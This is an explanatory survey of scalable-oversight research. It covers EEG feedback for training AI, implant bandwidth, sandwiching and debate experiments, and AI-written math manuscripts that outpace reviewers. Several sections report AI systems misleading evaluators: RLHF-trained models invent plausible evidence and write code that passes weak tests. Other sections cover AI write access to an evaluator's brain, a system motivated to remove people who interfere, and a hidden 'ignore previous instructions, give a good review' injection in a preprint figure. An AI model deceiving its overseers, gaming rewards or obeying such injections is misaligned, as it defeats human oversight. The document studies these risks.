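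Late in training, arms that learned from these signals succeeded in 39% of attempts. The figure was 54% with a detailed reward written by hand, and 0% with only a reward for finishing the task and a penalty for collisions. Success rates varied widely within the first two groups. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025), a master's thesis on the same experiment, reports that the largest of three weights tried for the brain signal gave the best results. The experiment shows that a robot can learn from a signal this noisy. But nobody watched the simulated arm, so we don't know how well people would have judged its movements.

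*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to generative AI. The researchers recorded EEG from ten people as each judged 130 AI-generated images. They saw a prompt and an image, then pressed a button for "satisfied" or "unsatisfied". The best classifier predicted the answer with 80.68% accuracy from the two seconds of EEG that ended just before the press.

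The researchers then put the classifier in a loop with an image generator. When the classifier estimated that the viewer was dissatisfied, a language model criticised the image and rewrote the prompt, and the generator tried again. The share of images that satisfied people rose from about 65% to 92% with GPT-4o's image generator, and from 3% to 28% with the weaker Stable Diffusion XL. The brain signal determined whether the language model revised the prompt, but carried no information about what to change. The study compared the results with each generator's first image, so it doesn't separate the benefit of the brain signal from the benefit of rewriting the prompt several times.

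These signals do not yet carry more information than ordinary feedback. A button with two equally likely answers conveys one bit per press. If the classifier is wrong 19.3% of the time for each answer, its output conveys about 0.29 bits about the same choice, so the mathematician with her two proofs would do better to press the button. The signals could still be valuable to someone who can't press one, and Zhang and colleagues designed their interface for people with speech or motor impairments.

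### What the signal carries

The robot studies worked partly because anyone can see a robot drive into an obstacle. Akinola and colleagues recommend the method for tasks that a person can easily assess. An error-related potential shows that someone has noticed an apparent mistake, so it depends on their understanding as much as a spoken judgement does. If the mathematician reads page 31 without seeing the gap, *p* stays low and the flawed proof earns a reward close to 1.

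She might also miss an error because she was bored, and the software would treat that as approval too. Akinola and colleagues suggest lack of engagement as one possible reason for their two failures. Disengagement is harder to notice with a brain recorder than with buttons, because the recorder keeps producing numbers when the person stops paying attention.

Better decoding would remove noise from the signal but not the evaluator's mistakes. Aouad and colleagues found that training on noisy labels can tolerate a lot of random error, so a classifier that is right only 60% of the time may be good enough for obstacles. Even perfect decoding wouldn't help with a proof whose flaw every reader overlooks.

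A recording may also capture reactions that the evaluator would reject on reflection. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, distinguishes brain states that a computer can decode from statements a person is willing to make. A person's brain may prepare a word she then suppresses or an action she then cancels. If the mathematician dislikes an unfamiliar notation at first and then decides it doesn't matter, her rating won't reflect the dislike, but a reward based on her brain activity might. Jiang thinks people would have to select and confirm what a device decodes before it could count as their own expression. This would sacrifice some of the speed that made the device attractive.

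Thumbs-up ratings encouraged flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a device that recorded users' pleasure before they had considered the answer could encourage even more.

### The capacity of current implants

The more ambitious proposals depend on implants. Current devices have between about a dozen and a few thousand channels, which are separate points for recording:

| Device | Approximate channels | Placement or use |
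|---|---|---|
| Synchron's Stentrode | 16 | Sits in a blood vessel and detects intended movements |
| Blackrock Neurotech's Utah array | 128 | Rigid electrodes that enter the cortex |
| Neuralink's implant | 1,000 | Threads in the motor cortex, mainly for moving a cursor |
| Paradromics' Connexus | 1,600 | Speech |
| Precision Neuroscience's array | 4,000 | Lies on the brain's surface |

A few hundred well-placed channels can be enough to restore speech, because scientists know which brain areas control it and software can infer the intended words. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported that a woman with motor neurone disease produced text at 62 words a minute by trying to speak, although about a quarter of the words were wrong. Ordinary conversation is about 160 words a minute.

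Enhancement is far more demanding. Some of its advocates estimate that an implant would need a few hundred million connections to exchange information with the brain even roughly as the brain's own parts do with each other. Going from 4,000 channels to 200 million would be a 50,000-fold increase. The implant would also produce heat, and might need optical fibres and a cooling system that passed through the skull.

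Norman, in an online reply about the 2023 neurotechnology workshop, agrees that electrodes won't scale this far but considers them only the first generation of products. Ultrasound, for example, could measure activity through soft tissue without damaging it, though at much coarser resolution than single neurons. According to *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, the 16 participants judged that the approaches most likely to help with alignment were also the least feasible and would take the longest. They worried that the hardware might arrive after artificial general intelligence. Their rankings came from a two-hour session, so they are best read as informed impressions.

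The benefit may also grow more slowly than the number of channels. Jiang distinguishes between the device's capacity, the information software can decode, and the information a person can use or express. Adding electrodes directly increases the device's capacity. The other two may increase much more slowly, because extra electrodes make it easier to detect a person's next intention but may do little to make her form it sooner.

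### Whether bandwidth is the bottleneck

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister estimated that people act on information at about 10 bits per second. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that one can think of this as the number of yes-or-no decisions a person can make each second. They based the estimate on past studies rather than a large set of new experiments, according to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*.

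One of their examples is an advanced typist, who types 120 words a minute, or about 10 keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit of information, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. By the same measure, the woman in the Stanford study produced about 5 bits a second, before accounting for errors. The human senses take in roughly a billion bits a second, about 100 million times as much as people act on.

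Estimates for speech are somewhat higher. Speech carries about 39 bits a second across 17 languages, according to research cited in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). But a listener can predict much of what comes next from the conversation so far, and *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) estimates that conversational English carries about 13 bits a second once a language model accounts for that context.

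The main criticism of Zheng and Meister's limit comes from Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, and is summarised in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* They argue that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which Zheng and Meister left out and which engages most of the nervous system's neurons. Standing up or recovering from a stumble, for example, requires a huge number of rapid adjustments. But Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that he found Zheng and Meister's argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Judging a proof is a conscious task, so this criticism gives little support to the idea of a high-bandwidth evaluator.

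Jiang raises the possibility that the brain contains a stream of plans or meanings faster than behaviour, which would help Musk's case more. The estimates don't rule this out, because they all come from people who were using their bodies to respond, but nobody has measured such a stream. Jiang doubts that it could be many orders of magnitude faster than behaviour, since the brain evolved to control a body that moves at a certain speed.

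Matt Angle of Paradromics, which makes one of the implants in the table, accepts a figure of 10 to 50 bits a second for human output. In *AI is Not the Bottleneck in BCI*, he still argues for high-resolution implants on the grounds that human experience also includes rich sensation and control of a whole body. That is a good reason to build implants for people who are paralysed or blind, but it does not suggest that an evaluator could deliver her judgements much faster.

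Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, thinks the limit is the speed of human thought rather than communication bandwidth. He argues that an advanced AI system trying to help would understand people well from speech alone, so more bandwidth would add little.

The example of the two proofs supports him. The mathematician's choice takes one bit, but if she spends four hours on the proofs, she could express 144,000 bits in that time at 10 bits a second. Reading isn't the main difficulty either. At an ordinary 250 words a minute, she could read forty pages of about 500 words each in 80 minutes, but finding the gap on page 31 might take months. An instant connection would save her only the reading time, and she might still not understand what came through it.

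Bandwidth matters more when a judgement is easy and time is short. If a robot is about to knock over a glass, an error-related potential from an observer's brain could stop it before she reached a button. The same might apply to an AI agent about to delete the wrong files, provided the observer recognised the mistake. This is the most plausible form of faster supervision, and it applies to work that the observer can already judge.

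### How long a speed-up would last

niplav's central objection is that a link offers only a constant-factor gain. A person at a keyboard can already rate answers, inspect a network or analyse a system's behaviour. A BCI might let her do the same things twice as fast, but a system that then became twice as fast or as capable would cancel the advantage.

Suppose an implant makes a reviewer ten times faster, and that she previously had just enough time to review everything. If the amount of work doubles every *T* months, a speed-up by a factor of *k* keeps her ahead for:

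T × log₂ *k* months

With a doubling time of four months, chosen only for illustration, the tenfold gain lasts about 13 months. A twofold gain lasts four months, and a hundredfold gain lasts about 27. Each further tenfold improvement in the reviewer adds about 13 months.

The implants might also keep improving. OpenAI expects AI to speed up Merge Labs' research in bioengineering, neuroscience and device engineering. But the reviewer's own speed would also have to double every four months to keep her lead in this example. Software can improve that quickly, but new implants need surgery, clinical trials and regulatory approval. AI assistants have an advantage over implants because a developer can improve them with the same advances that make the evaluated systems stronger.

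A more persuasive reply is that 13 months could be enough if they came at the right time. Shulman doubts that the available enhancements would let people keep pace with advanced AI for more than a few weeks or months. He thinks their value would lie in better early decisions, above all in successfully aligning the first such systems. The reviewer in the example would then have to use her 13 months to make later systems trustworthy, because she could not keep reviewing everything they did. Shulman also thinks an implant could enhance an adult only so much, because much of the variation in people's mental abilities arises in early brain development.

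The formula treats enhancement as extra speed, which may understate its value. A much larger working memory might let a person understand a proof that she could not have understood before, however long she spent on it. niplav allows for this by counting an increase in intelligence as part of the constant factor. The increase would still be a one-time gain unless the enhanced people could go on enhancing themselves, and it would face the hardware problems already described.

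### Competition from systems without people

The human bottleneck that niplav describes would put a person and an AI system working together at a disadvantage against AI systems working alone. If the system takes one minute to write a proof and the person takes four hours to check it, a system working alone could write about 240 proofs in the time the pair finishes one. An implant that let the person check proofs ten times faster would reduce the ratio to about 25 to one.

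The difference matters less when people aren't paying for speed. A hospital or a court might want a person to approve each decision even if that takes longer, and a law could require every competitor to do the same. But such rules would protect the evaluator's role with or without an implant. They also wouldn't solve the performance problem, because she could approve a decision without being able to tell whether it was right.

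Musk would answer that the person and the system are no longer rivals once they have merged. This assumes that the system's goals already fit the person's. niplav points out that if they don't, a system that single-mindedly pursues its own goals has a motive to remove anyone who can interfere. Merging could then make an aligned system easier to work with, but it wouldn't align a system with other goals.

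Implants that improved thinking would help people who make AI more powerful as well as those who make it safer. niplav considers a link useful for safety only if it favours safety research, for example because its maker supplies it only to safety-minded organisations.

### The danger of write access

Enhancement and merging require write access to the evaluator's brain, which an AI system could use to influence the person who was supposed to judge it. Everyone has some practice at resisting manipulation through speech and writing, since other people try it constantly, but niplav argues that brains have no comparable defence against an adversary that acts on neurons directly. Limiting the system to a few bits and a few brain regions would reduce the danger, but it would also make the link less useful. Shulman likewise sees no sense in giving an advanced system read and write access to human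 brains if nobody trusts it yet.

Write access is especially dangerous when the reward comes from the same brain. If a system could stimulate the mathematician's brain and received a reward whenever she felt convinced, the easiest way to get the reward might be to make her feel convinced without a sound proof. Her feedback would then contain no information about the work, even though she might feel more certain than ever.

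A read-only link avoids this danger and should be enough for richer approval signals. The system would still learn a good deal about human psychology from it, which could help it persuade the evaluator by ordinary means. An enhancement implant could also connect to a separate, simpler computer that the evaluated system could not reach. The mathematician would then read the proof on a screen, as she does now, and the implant would help only if it made her better at mathematics.

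## How well people judge work beyond their own ability

Researchers can test how well people judge difficult AI work, with and without AI assistance. In a typical experiment, evaluators answer questions that are hard for them, and the researchers compare their answers with the correct ones. Human experts could still outperform most of the AI systems in these experiments, so the researchers put the evaluators at a disadvantage by recruiting non-experts, setting short time limits or hiding the source text.

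### Sandwiching

Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, uses an AI system that is more capable at some task than the non-experts who supervise it, but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the system without help from the experts. They are in roughly the position everyone would be in with a superhuman system, except that the experts check the results at the end.

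In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version at Anthropic, using answer keys instead of experts. Ten paid participants, five on each of two tasks, answered four-option multiple-choice questions. One task used exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering many specialised subjects. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read the story. Participants could question a 52-billion-parameter chat model however they liked. The researchers compared their accuracy with the model's own accuracy and with the same participants' accuracy without the model.

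| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of participants with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model through a simple chat window beat its best solo result by about ten points on both tasks. Participants reported that it helped to ask for specific facts before asking for an answer, and to ask about each option as a separate true-or-false question. The result is encouraging for the view that AI assistance can extend human judgement.

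The design made success easier in two ways. Bowman and colleagues dropped one participant from each task who had scored far higher than the others without the model (84% and 89%), because sandwiching needs people who lack the relevant skill. They also revealed the correct answer after each question, so participants could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. A mathematician judging proofs of an open conjecture couldn't learn this way, because no one yet knows whether the conjecture is true.

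The participants were also overconfident. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. Bowman and colleagues saw people accept false claims because the model made them sound plausible, and did not think the method was reliable enough for high-stakes decisions.

### Evaluators before and after RLHF

Bowman's participants questioned a model that stayed the same throughout, but the pessimistic argument is about what happens when a model is trained to win human approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They recruited 35 experienced readers to judge a model's answers to QuALITY questions and ten students with Python experience to judge programs, using 250 questions for each task. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer or ten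 for each program, and didn't know whether it came from the model before or after RLHF.

The researchers tried two reward models on the reading task. One was trained on people's judgments of similar answers, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies from two models. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study found that students checked programs with a few simple tests.

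| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while the models' accuracy barely changed. On the reading questions, which had two options, evaluators did worse than chance when the model was trained with the task-specific reward. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, so they hadn't become lazier. The trained reading model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that could pass all the tests an evaluator wrote and still be wrong. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the trained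 model misled people far less often.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found problems with what had looked like direct confirmation that RLHF teaches models to exploit their judges. In the reading task, the training software had cut the stories so short that, in about 87% of examples, the remaining text was not enough to work out the answer. The reward models received none of the story. In the programming task, the software had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

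Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward on a newer model and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. But that pattern also disappeared when they used the newer model with the cuts restored, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result. They retested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations.

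Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of the critique. They said truncation is common in training software, and that they had deliberately hidden the story from the reward model because real evaluators don't have time to check long sources.

The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes people worse judges. It leaves a narrower finding, that people became worse at judging a model after it was trained on a reward that barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Pessimists expect rewards for superhuman work to have this fault. However, Wen's reading model usually didn't have enough of the story to answer correctly, so becoming more persuasive was almost the only way it could raise its reward. A superhuman system might also be able to raise its reward by doing better work.

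### Debate with human judges

Experiments on debate usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Julian Michael and colleagues introduced this comparison in 2023 and had the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of their human judges' mistakes to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence.

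*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known positive result. The debaters had read a story, and judges who had not read it decided which of two answers about it was right. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without one, according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of research on persuasion by language models. Letting judges interrupt with questions made little difference.

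Khan and colleagues also made the debaters and consultants more persuasive and measured the effect on language model judges. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate because the extra skill helped consultants more when they argued for the wrong answer. This supports Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, as long as someone is there to refute it.

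The main limit of this experiment is that the judges lacked information rather than ability. Anyone who can read could settle a question about a short story once a debater pointed to the right passage. The mathematician already has all forty pages, and she might still not see the gap if a debater directed her to page 31.

Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested more kinds of task, with weaker language models as the judges. Debate beat consultancy, but they warned that consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant is wrong half the time. They said the evidence would be stronger if debate clearly beat a judge who answered alone without the source text, or even matched a judge who had the text, but they found neither result.

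They also tried an *open* version, in which the strong model chooses which answer to defend. This is closer to everyday use, where a person usually gets an answer from one model and must decide whether to accept it. Overall, judges were not consistently more accurate with open debate than with open consultancy. They were more accurate with debate when the strong model had chosen the wrong answer, but somewhat less accurate when it had chosen the right one. Debate could still be worthwhile for training, since it makes the reward less likely to reinforce mistakes.

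*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people online with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and asked them to judge factual claims about it. Both groups were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, and were less likely to switch from a true answer to a false one. People with mainstream views benefited more. Among sceptics, debate also reduced overconfidence.

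*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared human judges with AI judges over 200 debates. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, and neither knew the judge's initial belief. People corrected their mistakes, but the weaker models did not. If this holds more widely, experiments with weak models as judges may underestimate how much debate can help people. The study's consultants argued for positions the researchers had assigned, so it doesn't show that debate is better than asking a good model for its own answer.

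### Confirmation bias

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue that oversight methods should be compared with simply asking the model. If a system is right 75% of the time, an evaluator who accepts all its answers is also right 75% of the time, so an oversight method has to beat that score to be worth using. They reanalyse Bowman's experiment and add two new ones in the paper, which they presented at the AAAI conference in January 2026.

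In Bowman's data, participants did worse on exam questions when they talked to the model for longer. They sent an average of 4.5 messages for questions they got right and 5.6 for those they got wrong. In a replication by the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model said.

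Such a rule could produce most of the original gain. Suppose a participant knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses the rest. With four options, she scores 55% on her own. Suppose also that the model is right 60% of the time, both on the questions she knows and on those she doesn't. If she uses its answers for the questions she doesn't know, together they score 76%. These numbers are invented but close to Bowman's real ones, even though the participant never judges an argument. She contributes only facts the model lacks, so her contribution disappears once the model knows them too.

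The evidence for this explanation is indirect. People probably talk for longer about questions they find difficult, which would produce the same pattern even if they were evaluating the model's arguments carefully. On the reading task, conversation length was not linked to accuracy, and the story contained everything participants needed, so factual knowledge can't easily explain the improvement. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people and models may have contributed different skills on that task.

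For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 192 people online and chose questions that these participants would know little about. Each person got four questions with two options, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. An OpenAI chat model had earlier answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants gave a first answer, questioned the model for as long as they liked and then answered again. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation, as in a one-round debate.

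Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, but they would have scored 75% by adopting the model's original answers. They correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions the model had originally got wrong, and missed roughly 100 of the 576 it had got right. In 20 of the 72 cases, participants contributed little because the model gave the correct answer during the conversation. In 40 others, they caught the model in a contradiction or worked out the answer from what it told them. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work on a system that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

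Reading both arguments didn't improve accuracy overall, but it did help on the questions that the model had got wrong. That resembles the result of open debate with model judges, but it comes from an analysis that the researchers had not planned.

In the second experiment, people had much more time and better tools. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks, for $17.50 a question. They gave an initial probability for each option, read an answer from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, but participants knew only that most were correct. Half the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

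The lists didn't help. People with them scored 73%, and people without them scored 74%. This may be partly because experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

More worryingly, research made people in both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened among later participants, who earned an extra $15 for nearly every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, saying that people who found support for some of an answer's claims took this as support for its conclusion. Similarly, if the mathematician confirmed that thirty lemmas in a flawed proof were true, she would probably trust the proof more, although she would have learned nothing about the gap.

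A separate group of ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers held good researchers back, but the pattern is what one would expect if most people who saw those answers accepted them.

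Recchia and colleagues then tried to use the best judges' work to improve AI judgements. They trained GPT-4o on 72 records of how the two top performers had researched their questions, but it did no better than when they asked it for an answer directly.

These results are evidence against two simple kinds of help on questions with two options, but they don't rule out every method. The two-sided arguments did help where judges most needed it. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges using an oversight method had done better than judges who only heard a modern frontier model argue for its preferred answer.

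### Combining human and AI ratings

People can also contribute without being better judges than the AI, provided they make different mistakes. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* by fact-checking AI-written text. They used an AI rater's confidence to decide how to combine its ratings with human ratings, and the combined ratings were more accurate than either set alone.

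Suppose an AI rater judges 100 claims. It is confident about 80 and gets 76 of them right, but it gets only 10 of the other 20 right, for a total of 86. If people judge those 20 instead and get 14 right, the combined total is 90. People can therefore improve the result without being better raters overall, as long as they are better on the claims the AI is unsure about and the AI can identify those claims.

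Jain and colleagues also gave the human raters an AI assistant, which improved their accuracy. Raters relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. This fits what happened to Recchia's participants, who saw a complete AI answer before they began their research. One of Bowman's participants noticed the same danger and asked the model for separate facts first to avoid being "primed into believing false answers".

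Combining ratings helps less when people are rarely right where the AI is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a simple version of this approach on a wider range of tasks and found that it was only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even a perfect method for choosing between them could have added no more than 8.9 points.

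Older research found a similar pattern. A review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Recchia and colleagues, covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The studies from 2022 and 2023 alone didn't show the average loss, so it may not apply to newer systems. Still, the pattern is discouraging for superhuman work, where the AI is by definition better than its evaluators.

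### How success depends on the capability gap

Most of these experiments test one evaluator against one system. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, instead modelled how success changes as the system becomes more capable than its overseer. They treated oversight as a game between the two, and gave each player an Elo rating. If the overseer has a rating of *g* in a particular game and the system has a rating of *h*, the standard Elo formula, which is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, gives:

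P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((h − g)/400))

If the system is 400 points ahead, the overseer wins about 9% of the time.

Each player also has a rating for general ability, and the model describes how general ability translates into skill at a given game. Extra ability makes no difference while the player is too weak to play the game at all. Skill then rises in a straight line until the player has mastered the game, when it levels off. The slope can differ between the overseer's role and the system's role. For example, if 400 extra points of general ability add only 100 points of skill in some game, an overseer 400 points weaker than the system but otherwise evenly matched still wins 36% of the time.

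Engels and colleagues used language models as the players and fitted these curves to four games. They then calculated how well *nested* oversight would work, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a model stronger still. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, the success rates were:

| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
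| Mafia (a game of finding hidden enemies) | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further for stronger systems. Adding more steps to the chain doesn't necessarily help, because every step has to succeed. Suppose the rules of a game give the overseer a head start of 400 points, and each point of general ability is worth one point in the game. A single step of 400 points succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, each succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time.

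Debate did much better than the other games, probably because more capable debaters were no harder to judge. Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions stayed equally difficult throughout, so the more capable judges may have won because they already knew the answers, not because they were better at evaluating arguments. A superhuman system would work on questions that its judges couldn't answer. Recchia and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Sinha and colleagues in which language models often failed to refute subtly wrong programs, even for problems they could solve themselves, so checking a solution was apparently harder than producing one on those tasks.

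The exact percentages apply only to the models and games tested, and no people took part. The results are more useful for showing that the same gap in ability can leave an overseer with an even chance of success in one task and almost none in another.

### AI systems that out-persuade experts

An evaluator may also face a system that argues better than anyone she has met. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, found in a June preprint, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

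The experts in this study were competing with the AI, not judging its arguments, so the result doesn't show that an AI system can talk a mathematician into accepting a flawed proof. Greater persuasiveness also doesn't always make judgements worse. An evaluator's accuracy depends on whether a system is more convincing when it is right than when it is wrong, which can't be measured with donations because they have no correct answer. In Khan's experiments, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate because both sides had improved.

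The result makes it riskier to rely on feeling convinced. People learn from experience roughly how far to trust a good argument from a colleague, and that experience may mislead them about a system that can argue better than any colleague. The risk is greatest when the evaluator hears only one side, as when she asks a single system to explain its own work.

### Questions without an answer key

All the accuracy figures in these experiments depend on somebody knowing the right answer. Bowman's team had exam answer keys. Wen's team had test suites for the programs and the verdicts of readers who had no time limit. Recchia's team had experts check the answers to questions on law, medicine and Lojban. For an open conjecture, nobody would know whether the mathematician had chosen the right proof, so nobody could calculate her error rate or tell whether a critique or a debate had lowered it.

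These experiments measure only mistakes that some person can recognise, and the mistakes in superhuman work may be of a kind that no one recognises. If debate raises accuracy from 60% to 88% on questions about stories, a developer who uses it on new mathematics has to assume that it works there too. That assumption is more reasonable if the method keeps working as the questions get harder and the gap in ability grows, so Recchia and colleagues want future experiments to vary the difficulty of the questions as well as the strength of the models.

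Formal proof could extend the range of such tests. Researchers could ask mathematicians to judge new proofs written in ordinary language, then translate the proofs into a language such as Lean to see who was right. No similar check exists for the pension plan. For research tasks that are hard to supervise, Bowkis and colleagues also consider improving human judgement directly, by choosing and training evaluators carefully or by having AI agents point out the important decisions in their work. They expect these measures to fall short.

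Experience outside the laboratory might eventually provide some of the missing evidence, since bad judgements sometimes have visible consequences, but there is little such experience so far. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI developer using debate or any similar oversight protocol in production.

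## What happens where AI work already outruns its reviewers

By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were producing mathematics and software faster than people could check them. Reviewers may fall behind because they lack time or because they lack ability, and strictly speaking, only a lack of ability is the performance problem. A lack of ability is also much harder to establish, because reviewers who haven't understood a proof after two months may just need more time.

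### Mistakes that anyone could catch

About one in 277 biomedical papers published in the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues found this by auditing nearly 2.5 million papers, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. The sharpest rise, in mid-2024, coincided with the spread of AI writing tools. The journals' reviewers could have caught these mistakes, since checking that a cited paper exists takes a minute and no expertise. They evidently didn't look, either because they lacked time or because they weren't paying attention.

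Reviewers can save time by asking an AI model to assess a paper, which creates a new way to cheat. Nick Brown, who investigates flawed research, found an instruction to AI models hidden in a figure of a preprint, in tiny letters the same colour as the graph. The instruction was to ignore previous instructions and give the paper a good review. A journal published the paper and later retracted it. No human reviewer would have followed the instruction, but one who relied on an AI model might have passed on its assessment as her own judgement.

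### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In August 2026 OpenAI published ten mathematical results by an internal model, each with a proof in Lean. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) gives the document's length as 249 pages. OpenAI said the main results on these problems had not advanced for at least a decade. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI said that its staff had helped to prepare the manuscripts and took responsibility for their correctness.

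OpenAI's next large release came with much less assurance. On 6 October, it released 722 manuscripts about 372 open problems in a public repository, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The average result took about as much computing as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

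International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science and a claimed solution to a problem in operator algebras that has been open since the 1940s. OpenAI's model also reportedly proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis says that the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function all have a real part of ½, while the weaker form says that none has a real part above 7/8. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, who wrote that a person who proved this would get "an instant Fields Medal".

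Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had Lean proofs of 300 main results for the 719 manuscripts left after early withdrawals, or about 42%. That percentage is a rough measure of coverage, because it compares results with manuscripts, and several manuscripts can belong to one problem. A company representative said OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

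According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledged that some results without Lean proofs might be flawed. It promised to correct errors quickly and keep earlier versions public.

The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. It also revised 14 others, mostly to repair proofs, correct statements or clarify assumptions, according to Retraction Watch. That makes 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or about 2.4%, but this is a poor estimate of how many contain errors, because some revisions only improved clarity and one day is very little time to look for mistakes. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, expects people to find more. Andrew Sutherland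 of MIT thinks most of the results are correct or fixable, but that some proofs will have errors, possibly serious ones.

Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI found it in an internal audit. If outside experts found a fatal mistake within a day, people can still review at least some of these papers effectively. An internal audit would be weaker evidence of this, because it may have relied partly on AI systems.

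### The problems the model didn't solve

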